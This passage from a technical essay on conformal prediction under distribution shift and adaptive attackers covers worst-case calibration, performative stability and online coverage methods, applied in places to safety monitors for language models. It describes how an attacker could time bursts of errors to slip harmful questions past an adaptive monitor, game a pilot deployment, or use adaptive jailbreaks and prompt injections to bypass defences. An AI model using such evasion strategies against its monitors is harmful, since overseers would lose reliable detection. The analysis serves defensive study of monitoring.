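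The defender could instead have a language model write many hostile messages and take the worst score among them. Csillag and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate people's behaviour. The defender's search protects against an attacker who searches in the same way and no harder. Suppose, as an extreme case, that scores under different messages are independent and follow the same distribution for every question. With a 90% target, an attacker who tries twice as many messages as the defender reduces coverage to 0.9², or 81%, and one who tries ten times as many reduces it to 35%. If all messages have the same effect, extra attempts gain nothing. The defender can't tell from their own search alone how much a longer one would find.

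*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes a way to go beyond a finite sample by training a generator on examples of changes and applying smoothing to its internal variables. The certificate then covers all changes that the generator produces within a certain range, but not those it can't produce.

The defender can also work backwards from the text that arrives, because deleting tokens reverses inserting them, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. If an attacker has inserted at most three tokens into a text that now has 200, the original is one of about 1.3 million shortened versions, whereas there are roughly 10²⁰ ways to insert three tokens. The defender can keep the ordinary threshold and include any answer that scores within it on at least one shortened version. If the attacker's text is confined to a known part of the input, as with the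 peers' messages in Hu and Su's experiments, deleting that part recovers the original question and ordinary calibration works again. The deletion also removes anything useful that honest peers wrote.

A less drastic option is to restrict what peers can send. If three peers may each send only one of four option letters, there are 64 possible transcripts, so a defender with 1,000 calibration questions can find every maximum exactly with 64,000 model calls. The guarantee then holds whichever letters the peers choose, but honest peers can no longer explain their answers.

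## Modelling how the test data respond to the deployed system

A guarantee against every possible message protects the defender from attacks that may never come. People often respond to a deployed system in a fairly regular way, and a defender who knows their response rule can predict the test data each threshold would produce. The test distribution then depends on the threshold, but the defender can still reweight toward it because each threshold has its own predictable distribution.

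Suppose, in the running example, that attackers lose interest as the threshold rises, because pressure then removes fewer answers. At any threshold t of 0.8 or more, they pressure a share 5(1 − t) of contexts. At the clean threshold of 0.90, that is half of all contexts, and coverage is 85.5%. A defender who knows this rule can solve

t − 5(1 − t) × t(1 − t) = 0.9,

where the left-hand side is the coverage at t after attackers have responded to it. The solution is 0.926, at which attackers pressure 37% of contexts. Protecting against every possible share would require 0.949. But if the rule is wrong and attackers pressure every context, coverage at 0.926 is only 86%.

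### Feedback covariate shift

The test data's response to the deployed system is easiest to know when the defender creates it. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies an engineer who measures the fitness of some proteins, such as their brightness, trains a model on the results and uses it to design a fitter protein. The new protein depends on the training data and tends to come from a region where the model has seen few examples, but the relation between a protein and its fitness stays the same. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift.

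Their method also uses the training data for calibration. For each candidate fitness y, the engineer does the following.

1. Add the designed protein to the n training examples, with y as its fitness.
2. For each training example, leave it out and work out the design distribution that the other n examples would have produced. The example's weight is the likelihood ratio of its protein under that distribution.
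3. Weight the designed protein by its likelihood ratio under the actual design distribution.
4. Divide the weights by their total, and keep y if its score is at most the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores.

As for ordinary weights, the proof works by comparing orderings of the n + 1 examples. If the designed protein were example i, the engineer would have trained on the others, which would have given a different design distribution. Any ordering that ends in example i has a density equal to the weight from step 2 times a factor common to all orderings. The normalised weights are therefore the probabilities that each example is the designed one, and coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any n. The guarantee requires that the design procedure not depend on the order of its training data and never propose a protein that the training distribution could not have produced.

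The weights change with y because y is part of the training data in step 2. With 96 examples and 111 candidate values, computing the weights requires training about 10,800 models. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, 97 models are enough because each prediction is a linear function of y.

The engineer can compute the weights because they chose the design procedure. If the procedure has no explicit formula, they can run it many times to estimate the distribution of its outputs. They often know the training distribution too, for example when a laboratory made the training proteins by random substitutions.

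Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so the true fitness of every possible design was known. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, Fannjiang's team trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and drew one design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). A larger λ more strongly favours proteins with higher predictions.

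With a 90% target, coverage for blue fluorescence peaked at 92.4%, with 96 training proteins and λ = 6. But in the hardest settings, many intervals contained the entire range of measured fitness. Ordinary weights, which treat the design distribution as fixed, have no guarantee here, but they often gave wider intervals rather than too little coverage. The two methods agreed more closely with more training data or a smaller λ, because a single example then had less influence on the design.

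With plenty of data, the engineer can avoid the recomputation by holding out separate calibration examples. Once the model is fixed, the design distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data, so ordinary weights are valid. Fannjiang and colleagues did this for proteins in the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with 10,000 calibration examples in each of 500 trials. Coverage was very close to 90% for all seven values of λ, but at the highest value more than 17% of the designs had infinite prediction sets.

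The same separation works against an attacker who studies the model but not the threshold. However, an attacker who responds to the threshold also responds to the calibration data.

### Weights for any joint distribution

Fannjiang and colleagues allow one round of feedback. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution of calibration and test data that has a density f. The weight of example i is the probability that it is the test example, given all n + 1 examples without their order:

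weight of i = (sum of f over all orderings that end in i) / (sum of f over all orderings).

For exchangeable data, all orderings have the same density and every weight is 1/(n + 1). The theorem also covers an adversary who reads the whole calibration set before choosing the test case, because the adversary's strategy and the random calibration data together define a joint distribution.

To compute the weights, the defender has to know how likely every ordering is, at least up to a common factor. That requires knowing how the adversary would have acted if the calibration data had been different. The number of orderings is also a problem, since 20 calibration examples and one test example can be ordered in 21! ways, or about 5 × 10¹⁹.

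Both problems shrink when a learning system chooses its own data over several rounds. The density then splits into the probability of each input given the past and the probability of each answer given its input. The answer terms are the same in every ordering, so they cancel, leaving only the system's own selection probabilities, which the defender knows. With 32 initial examples and five rounds, the exact weights still involve about 52 million terms, so Prinster and colleagues use only the most recent rounds. Keeping two rounds reduces the number of terms to 1,332, but the weights are then approximate and the exact guarantee no longer holds.

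On the same fluorescent proteins, the approximate weights kept coverage above the target in all five design rounds, while ordinary calibration and the one-round method fell below it at times. A version with a neural network kept coverage over ten rounds when it used the last three or four rounds, but some intervals were infinite. Limiting how strongly the system could favour particular inputs made the intervals finite without losing coverage.

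These experiments used selection probabilities that the defender controlled. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that density ratios are difficult to evaluate, particularly for high-dimensional data, and that this is a practical barrier to using such methods. A common shortcut computes a separate ratio for each example by comparing the old decision rule with the new one, but *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this doesn't explicitly account for dependence between rounds.

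The theorem also doesn't guarantee an informative prediction set. If the attacker sends a message that could never have occurred in calibration, every ordering that places it among the calibration examples has zero density. The test example then gets all the weight, and the prediction set excludes nothing. The defender can avoid this by weighting scores instead of messages. In the running example, pressured scores have density 2s, so each clean score s gets a weight proportional to 2s, and the population-level threshold is 0.949. But a defender who knows the distribution of pressured scores can compute that threshold directly, without weights.

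### Stable points and the strength of the response

A defender who doesn't know the response rule can deploy a system, see how the data change and adjust. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they face. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Let D(f) be the distribution of data after a predictor f is deployed. A predictor f* is stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on D(f*), so retraining on the data it produces gives no reason to change it.

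The idea also applies to thresholds. Suppose the defender in the running example doesn't know how attackers respond but can measure the share of pressured contexts after each change and recalibrate for that share.

| Round | Threshold | Pressured share in response | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 50% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 0.932 | 34% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 0.924 | 38% | 89.7% |
| 4 | 0.926 | 37% | 90.1% |

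The process settles at 0.926, the threshold that a defender who knew the rule would have computed, but coverage was below the target in two of the four rounds. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier method for interacting agents converges to a stable distribution but does not guarantee coverage after each update.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when a defender can guarantee coverage on the stable distribution D(f*). They measure the strength of the response by a number L such that

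TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × d(f, g) for all predictors f and g,

where TV is the total variation distance and d is a distance between predictors. For example, a bank might lend to everyone with a credit score of at least θ, and a loan might change a borrower's probability of repaying by λ. Moving the cut-off affects only applicants between the old and new values. If the density of credit scores is at most B, L is λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, L is 0.4.

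Now suppose the defender has found a predictor f̂ within a distance ε of f*, and calibrates it on fresh data from D(f̂). By the rank argument, coverage on D(f̂) is at least 1 − α. Moving from D(f̂) to D(f*) can lower it by no more than the total variation distance between them, which is at most Lε. This gives

coverage on D(f*) ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%. In simulations with normally distributed answers and 2,000 calibration examples, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that when the product Lε was at most 0.3, coverage depended almost entirely on that product and stayed above the bound.

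### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both coverage on the stable distribution and informative prediction sets in every environment with that L. Their proof uses a case with one possible input and two possible answers, 0 and 1. The predictor is a number θ between 0 and 1, and retraining sets it to the share of answers equal to 1. Deploying θ changes this share to θ + ε, capped at 1 − ε, in one environment, and to θ − ε, but at least ε, in the other.

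Both environments have L = 1. In the upward environment, retraining raises θ until it stops at 1 − ε, where nearly every answer is 1. In the downward environment, retraining lowers θ until it stops at ε, where nearly every answer is 0. If ε < α < 1/2, the only valid informative set is {1} in the upward environment and {0} in the downward one.

But for the same θ, the shares in the two environments differ by at most 2ε. With 1,000 observations and ε = 0.0005, a defender who deploys θ = 0.5 would have to distinguish a share of 50.05% from one of 49.95%. Since ε can shrink as the sample grows, no fixed number of observations is enough to distinguish all such pairs.

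When L is below 1, the defender can find the stable point, but small errors grow. Suppose the share of answers equal to 1 is a + Lθ. The stable value solves θ = a + Lθ, so it is a/(1 − L), and an error of δ in a becomes an error of δ/(1 − L) in the stable value. Halving a statistical error takes about four times as much data, so the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with no response, that is four times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. One of the two algorithms that Mahrous and Di Pietro propose achieves this rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The other requires fewer assumptions about the loss, but the data it needs grows as 1/(1 − L)³.

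The value of L depends on the unit of distance between predictors. Measuring θ from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 divides L by 100 without changing the environment. The boundary at 1 matters in the proof because L is also the rate at which a change in θ carries over to the next round of retraining there. In the example with pressured contexts, L is 1.25 in units of the threshold, yet recalibration settles quickly because each round reduces the error to about a quarter of its previous size. When L is above 1, no guarantee can cover every environment with that L, but a particular environment may still have one.

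### Which randomness the coverage averages over

The impossibility theorem is false if coverage averages over calibration samples, as the ordinary conformal guarantee does. One counterexample is a procedure that ignores the data and returns all answers with probability 1 − α and no answers otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α under every distribution, including the stable one. It also returns something other than the full set with probability α, which satisfies the theorem's very weak requirement for being informative. The procedure therefore meets both conditions at any L, although it is useless in practice.

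Mahrous and Di Pietro evaluate each returned set separately in their proof, so this procedure fails whenever it returns the empty set. Under this criterion, their argument shows that a defender who wanted valid and informative sets for most samples would have to return {1} most of the time in one environment and {0} most of the time in the other, even though samples from the two environments look almost the same.

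The lower bound on data for L below 1 has a similar problem. Its definitions average both coverage and informativeness over samples, but the proof treats a procedure as either always or never informative. Suppose α is 0.1 and the set {1} misses 10.5% of answers in the harder environment. A procedure that returns {1} nine times out of ten, and both answers otherwise, misses only 9.45%. It meets the averaged target and is informative 90% of the time. The proof therefore supports the stated rate only if every set must exclude an answer, or if shortfalls are counted separately for each sample. This problem does not affect how much data is needed to locate the stable point.

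A defender also may not need coverage at the stable point. In the construction with L = 1, deploying θ = 1 makes a share 1 − ε of the answers equal to 1 in both environments, so {1} is a valid and informative set for the data that arrive. The downward environment reaches its stable point only if the defender keeps retraining, and each round lowers θ by ε, so with ε = 0.0005 this takes about 2,000 rounds. More generally, a defender who keeps one predictor and calibrates on fresh data from its deployment gets the ordinary guarantee for any L, provided the data don't also respond to the threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro focus on the stable point because they expect defenders to retrain until the system settles.

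Their distribution D(f) depends on the predictor, not on the threshold the defender computes afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, instead study responses to the threshold. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, this method keeps a chosen average loss below a limit at every step, given a bound on how much a change in threshold can change that loss. They object that controlling a loss doesn't generally give coverage. However, the two are equivalent if the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise.

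### Credit scoring and simulations

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their smooth-loss algorithm on a public credit data set with simulated applicants who change their features in response to the model. The algorithm retrains for several rounds, averages the later predictors, deploys the average and calibrates on fresh data. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every strength of manipulation, while the coverage of a model calibrated on historical data fell well below 90% as manipulation increased. The algorithm's intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong, whereas those of the historically calibrated model hardly changed.

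This is good evidence against relying on historical calibration data, but not that reaching a stable point helps. The successful method retrained the model and used fresh calibration data, while the failing one did neither. If applicants respond only to the model, fresh calibration data alone should restore coverage for a fixed model.

The simulations test the theory more directly. For L between 0 and 0.7, the sample size needed to bring excess miscoverage below two percentage points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. This fits the predicted pattern, but the constant term makes the relative increase smaller at these sample sizes. At L = 0.5, the formula gives 525 examples, which is 2.6 times the 204 needed without a response, instead of four times. In the two environments with L = 1, the procedure failed in about 74% to 100% of runs, depending on the sample size. With 5,000 or more observations,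 it almost always returned both answers.

### Whether a hostile attacker has a stable response

Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction, since D(f) can describe any reaction to a deployed model. But defining D(f) doesn't guarantee that a stable point exists or that L is finite, both of which Mahrous and Di Pietro assume.

Some attackers have a stable response. If an attacker has a fixed list of messages, can send them for free and wants only to reduce coverage, their best message is the same at every threshold, so L is 0. In the running example, they pressure every context, and the stable threshold is 0.949. Modelling this attacker gives the same result as calibrating on the worst score. Modelling helps only when something limits the attacker, such as the cost of sending messages.

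If the defender also chooses between models, there may be no stable point. Suppose one message fools model A but not model B, and another fools B but not A. The attacker sends whichever message fools the deployed model, and retraining on the resulting data always favours the other model. Choosing A with probability q for each question, and B otherwise, doesn't make the response smooth. The attacker targets B when q is 0.49 and A when q is 0.51. The switch stays this abrupt however close the two values are to one half, so no finite L describes it. A large population of attackers with different costs could respond more gradually, because they wouldn't all switch at the same value of q.

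Attackers also remember earlier deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that in the basic form of performative prediction, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But an attacker who keeps successful messages can respond more harmfully to a threshold the second time it appears, which moves any stable point that existed before. Extensions that allow for memory need a model of how this knowledge builds up.

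Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments and, if it is too large, limiting how strongly the predictor changes decisions. This is reasonable for borrowers, who have little reason to coordinate their behaviour during a pilot. But an attacker who knows about the pilot can ignore changes in the threshold until it ends. The defender would then underestimate L and collect too little data.

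## Correcting coverage from observed outcomes

An attacker can mislead a pilot deployment because the defender stops learning when it ends. A defender who finds out after every prediction whether the set contained the true answer can keep adjusting the threshold for as long as the system runs. They need no estimate of the test distribution, no allowed set and no model of the attacker. The guarantee is weaker, because it limits the share of answers missed over many rounds but not the probability of missing the next one.

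Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They point out that Cauchois and colleagues have to choose one conservative level in advance because they have no data on the size of the shift. A defender who observes outcomes can search for the right level as they arrive.

### Updating the error level

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed error level α with a level αₜ that changes each round. This level starts at α₁, which is usually set to α.

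1. Use the (1 − αₜ)-quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold. If αₜ is below 0, return every possible answer, and if it is above 1, return the empty set.
2. Observe the outcome. Let errₜ be 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a fixed step size.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which raises the threshold, and a hit raises the level by 0.001. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the level stays the same on average only if one prediction set in ten misses.

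If attackers pressure every context in the running example, the level that gives 90% coverage is 0.051, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.949. When the level starts at 0.1, its expected distance from 0.051 halves about every 37 rounds, even though the defender never learns about the pressure. Every hit or miss moves the level, so it never settles completely, and coverage keeps varying around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A smaller step reduces this noise but slows the response to a new shift.

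Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a 90% target and a step of 0.005. They refitted a standard volatility model on the last 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12. They show four cases in detail, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed. In these, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently with 10% probability. Because stock prices don't respond to anyone's prediction sets, the experiment tests how the method handles drift but not how it handles an attacker.

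### Why the average error approaches the target

The proof is short and assumes nothing about the data. If αₜ is below 0, the set contains every answer, so it can't miss and the level must rise. If αₜ is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

αₜ₊₁ at t = T: α₁ + γ(Tα − total errors),

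and this value also lies between −γ and 1 + γ. Rearranging,

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.91/10 = 0.091, so average error could differ from the 10% target by up to 9.1 percentage points.

Most of that range is above the 90% target, where the deviation is harmless. The level starts 0.1 above zero, so by the same argument there can be at most (0.1 + 0.01)/0.01 = 11 excess errors, or 1.1 points over 1,000 rounds. Coverage is then between 88.9% and 99.1%. After 10,000 rounds, the margins on both sides of 90% are a tenth as large.

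The proof holds for every sequence of hits and misses, so it also holds against an adaptive adversary, even one who sees the current threshold before choosing the next question.

### Errors in bursts

An attacker can still choose when the errors happen. Suppose they can make any question either so easy that the set always contains the answer or so hard that only a vacuous set does. They send easy questions until the level reaches 0.4, then switch to hard ones. Each miss lowers the level by 0.009, so it takes 45 misses in a row to bring the level below zero. The attacker then sends 405 easy questions to bring the level back to 0.4 and starts again.

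Each cycle has 45 errors in 450 rounds, an error rate of exactly 10%. That average would not be reassuring if the easy questions were trivial and the hard ones decided whether to release a dangerous document. A one-time calibration can also fail on the cases that matter most, but here the defender's own corrections lower the threshold before each burst of errors. A step of 0.05 would shorten the burst to nine errors but more than double the random variation in the level.

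### The cost of a tight long-run limit

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its error count closer to the target than even a perfect 90% rule would. Over a million independent rounds, the perfect rule's error count would have a standard deviation of 300. With the settings above, the adaptive method's count never exceeds the target by more than 11 or falls short by more than 91. It can stay this close only by widening the sets after a chance run of misses and narrowing them after a chance run of hits.

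Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this drawback is avoidable. They require the average error over T rounds to stay within a multiple of T^(−β) of the target on every sequence, so a larger β means tighter control. They then measure how far coverage strays from 1 − α, summed over all rounds, when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Ordinary calibration gives a total of order √T. For β up to ½, a method can meet the long-run requirement and still match that rate. For larger β, any method that meets the requirement has a total of at least order T^β, even if the distribution is known.

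Their method reaches these rates by following ordinary calibration and overriding it only when the long-run limit requires it. Adaptive conformal inference with steps that shrink over time deviates by order T^((1+β)/2). Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 at β = ½ and 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the best method. But the looser limit also lets an attacker cause more excess errors, because the number allowed grows with √T instead of staying fixed.

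### Full and empty sets

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) that a predictor can also meet the long-run target by ignoring the data and returning either every answer or none. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline. It spreads the sets containing every answer evenly over a fixed cycle and meets the target exactly at the end of each cycle, which is more precise than adaptive conformal inference.

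Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, conclude that long-run coverage does not guarantee reliable coverage at any particular time or informative prediction sets. They instead add up how far each round's coverage probability, given the past, is from the target. Their method tests for a change in the distribution and updates its calibration data when it detects one. Its total is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, whether the distribution jumps or drifts smoothly. But they assume the data are independent across rounds, which rules out an attacker who responds to earlier outcomes.

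A strong attacker can also turn adaptive conformal inference into the trivial predictor. If every question is so hard that only a vacuous set contains the answer, the level falls to around zero and stays there. After each miss, the defender returns about nine vacuous sets before the level rises enough for an informative one, which always misses. The vacuous sets alone bring long-run coverage to 90%.

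### Coverage by threshold and by group

Bastani and colleagues rule out this trick by requiring the right coverage separately for each threshold the defender uses. They divide the range of thresholds into m equal intervals and let the defender choose any groups of inputs, including overlapping ones. Their requirement, which they call multivalid coverage, is that for every group and interval, coverage must approach 1 − α over the rounds in which the input belonged to the group and the threshold fell in the interval. Alternating between full and empty sets fails this requirement because coverage is 100% at one threshold and zero at the other.

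In each round, the adversary sees the score function and the full history, then chooses a distribution of inputs and answers. The defender sees the input, draws a threshold at random and learns the answer afterwards. The adversary can therefore respond to earlier thresholds but doesn't see the current one. The bound for adaptive conformal inference would hold even if it did.

If a group and threshold interval occur together in n rounds, coverage in those rounds differs from the target by roughly 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A perfect rule would show about the same variation by chance. An earlier method had a margin of about √T/n, where T is the total number of rounds. If the combination occurs in 200 of 10,000 rounds, the margin is about 0.07 for the new method and 0.5 for the earlier one. The earlier method also required solving an exponentially large optimisation problem in every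 round, while the new one only keeps coverage records for each group and threshold.

The guarantee by threshold doesn't prevent bursts of misses. In the 450-round cycle above, the level rises through every value between 0 and 0.4 while the sets hit, and falls back through the same values nine times as fast while they miss. About one set in ten therefore misses at each threshold, so the attack satisfies the guarantee.

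Groups help if the attacker's targets are recognisable. If all 45 harmful questions concern medicine and the easy ones don't, coverage on medical questions is zero, and a defender who tracks medicine as a group will raise the threshold for them. The attacker can respond by sending easy medical questions too, but must then supply nine easy questions for every harmful one within each group the defender tracks.

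### What different opponents allow

Long-run coverage is possible against any adversary, so the more interesting question is how small the prediction sets can be. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2025, revised 2026) treat the problem as a repeated game with two payoffs per round: whether the prediction interval missed the outcome and how long it was. Approachability, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956, describes which target regions a player can force the average payoffs to approach, whatever the opponent does.

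The game is finite if the calibration data stay fixed. With n calibration scores, the defender has only n + 2 different intervals to choose from, and the opponent's answer matters only through which of those intervals contain it. In each round, the defender forecasts the probabilities of the opponent's possible moves and chooses the shortest interval whose forecast probability of missing the answer is at most α. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that among rounds with the same forecast, the opponent's moves occur about as often as predicted.

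The defender doesn't need to know what kind of opponent they face, because the long-run average error stays at or below α against all of them. However, the average length of the prediction intervals depends on the opponent.

| Opponent | Long-run average length |
|---|---|
| Scores exchangeable with the calibration scores | Same as ordinary calibration |
| Scores very nearly exchangeable | At most the next longer interval |
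| One lasting shift to a new distribution | The shortest available interval valid for that distribution |
| Unrestricted adversary | Only the maximum, 2L, is guaranteed |

The first row generally requires that α not be a multiple of 1/(n + 1), and the third has a similar technical condition. With 999 calibration scores, for example, "very nearly" means that the total variation distance from the calibration distribution must be below 0.0005 in almost every round. According to Principato and Stoltz, earlier work found that adaptive conformal inference produces longer intervals than ordinary calibration on exchangeable data, and that the extra length is proportional to the step size.

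An attacker who pressures every context in the same way counts as a lasting shift in this table, so the defender's prediction intervals eventually become only as long as the applied pressure requires. The guarantee in the last row can't be improved without limiting the opponent. Principato and Stoltz cite a 2026 proof that no method guarantees a useful length against every sequence. Their own results hold only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, so a defender can't use them to work out how long the strategy takes to adapt to a particular opponent.

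### When the defender sees only some answers

All of these methods require feedback after each round, at least on whether the set contained the true answer. A stock's volatility is public the next day, but finding out whether a message was dangerous may require a human expert. Recent methods need less feedback.

| Method | What the defender learns | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Hit or miss, every round | Adaptive |
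| Multivalid prediction | The true answer, every round | Adaptive |
| Semi-bandit method | The true answer after a hit, only the fact of a miss otherwise | Adaptive |
| OCPQ | The true answer in a small share of rounds, in which it makes no prediction | Oblivious |

Semi-bandit feedback arises when a person picks the right answer from a list of suggestions or reports that it isn't there. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* treats each of K possible thresholds as an option with an unknown loss and draws one at random each round, favouring those that have done well. If the resulting set contains the right answer, the defender can work out how every threshold would have done, but if it doesn't, they know only that every threshold giving a smaller set would also have missed.

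The method controls regret, the defender's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold. The paper's step from regret to coverage has a gap. Its bound on excess error includes a remainder, and the paper defines part of that remainder using the defender's own hits and misses. Substituting the definition shows that this part equals the excess error, so the inequality doesn't limit the excess error.

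The loss function does imply a limit on the share of misses. Apart from a size penalty that fades as T grows, the loss is 1 − α + α² for a miss and 2α − α² for a hit. A defender who always returned the set of all possible answers would never miss, so each miss adds (1 − α)(1 − 2α) to the regret against that policy, or 0.72 when α is 0.1. This comparison is fair even against an adaptive adversary, because the full set would have contained the answer whatever data the adversary chose in response. If average regret tends to zero, the share of misses therefore tends to zero instead of α, and the sets may be larger than necessary.

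The tests ran for 50,000 rounds, with results averaged over 50 runs. On ImageNet, with 200 thresholds and a scoring function that changed over time, error approached the 15% target. On the airfoil data, where the inputs shifted after a third of the rounds, the method kept error below 10% but produced larger sets than multivalid prediction, which received every answer. These results are much better than the theory guarantees. With the ImageNet settings, one term of the regret bound alone would allow an error rate of about 60%. The shifts were fixed in advance, so the tests didn't include the adaptive adversary that the theory covers.

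### Asking for labels instead of predicting

Skalse and colleagues go further and assume that the defender never learns how any prediction turned out. In each round, their method, OCPQ, either returns a prediction set or asks for the true answer. A safety monitor works this way if it handles most messages itself and passes a few to a human reviewer.

OCPQ requests the true label at random, with probability T^(−1/3), which is 10% for 1,000 rounds and 1% for a million. A threshold m keeps every label whose probability is within m of the most likely label's. The reward is 1 − m(1 − β) if the resulting set contains the true label, and zero if it doesn't or if the defender queries in that round. After a query, the defender can use the true label to calculate what every threshold would have earned. Dividing these rewards by the query probability gives unbiased estimates of each threshold's total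 reward. The defender then draws thresholds with probabilities that favour high estimated rewards.

The number β between 0 and 1 sets the balance between coverage and set size. Always returning every label would earn β per round. If regret is at most N, the defender's total reward is therefore at least βT − N, and since no round earns more than 1, the defender must cover at least that many answers. With |M| candidate thresholds, this gives

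expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1)/T^(1/3).

With six thresholds, the shortfall is about 37 percentage points over 1,000 rounds and 3.7 points over a million. Queries count as misses when coverage is calculated. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to query, based on the input and the history, can't improve on random queries in the worst case. If labels can arrive up to eight rounds late, the shortfall at most doubles.

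The guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary, and Skalse and colleagues leave adaptive ones to future work.

### A test on rewritten safety prompts

Their most relevant experiment uses WildGuardMix, a collection of language model prompts labeled by safety risk. Some prompts are ordinary, and others are adversarial, meaning they are worded to evade a safeguard. The task has 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. Skalse and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify prompts using 10,719 ordinary examples and no adversarial ones. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 0.785 on ordinary prompts and 0.591 on adversarial ones.

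They then ran OCPQ on 8,584 ordinary and 6,404 adversarial prompts as two separate streams, ten times each in random order. It queried labels in about 4.9% of rounds on the ordinary stream and 5.4% on the adversarial stream. Adversarial prompts required larger sets for the same coverage. The table shows results on the adversarial stream with β = 0.75 and the coverage the formula guarantees.

| Candidate thresholds | Average set size | Coverage | Guaranteed coverage |
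|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.75 | 77.6% | 54% |
| 64 | 2.99 | 72.1% | 48% |

With 64 thresholds, the defender could choose more precisely, which nearly halved the size of the sets but lowered coverage by 5.5 points. Adding more thresholds made little difference. Excluding the queries, about 76% of the smaller sets contained the true label. A reviewer would have about three labels to consider instead of 14, but the true one would be missing about a quarter of the time.

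Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ with adaptive conformal inference, which received every label and had a calibration set of 2,141 ordinary prompts. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the researchers describe the gap as surprisingly small given how few labels OCPQ used.

The adversarial prompts in this test were hard, but nobody wrote them in response to the monitor. Because each stream was in random order, its prompts were also exchangeable. A defender could therefore have labelled the first 345 adversarial prompts, about as many as OCPQ queried, calibrated on them once, and had the ordinary guarantee for the rest. Calibrating only once would fail against an attacker who changes tactics after calibration ends. OCPQ's guarantee would cover such a change if the attacker had planned it in advance, but not if they based it on which prompts the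 monitor had let through.

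## Whether an adaptive adversary leaves any test distribution to weight against

An attacker who sees which prompts a monitor lets through can use that information to choose the next ones, so the defender cannot predict them from any earlier sample. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks exposed weaknesses in some defences that had appeared robust against fixed attacks.

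Hu and Su argue that adaptive attackers rule out reweighting when a model reads other agents' messages. But two of the three difficulties in their argument would prevent reweighting even if the attacker never changed anything.

### Two definitions of the input

Hu and Su argue that reweighting fails whether or not the input includes the peers' messages. If the input is only the question, every weight is 1, so weighting gives the ordinary threshold. Coverage in the running example therefore stays at 81% when the attacker pressures every context.

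If the input also includes the messages, the attack is a covariate shift, but Hu and Su hold that its likelihood ratio doesn't refer to anything, because the attacker can replace the transcripts after seeing any estimate. They conclude that the defender faces "a worst-case problem, not a reweighting one", because no fixed test distribution exists to estimate.

### Weights that ignore the messages

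The weights are 1 whether or not the attacker adapts. Suppose the attacker announces a single transcript in advance and attaches it to every question from then on. The questions have the same distribution as before, so every weight is still 1 and coverage is still 81%.

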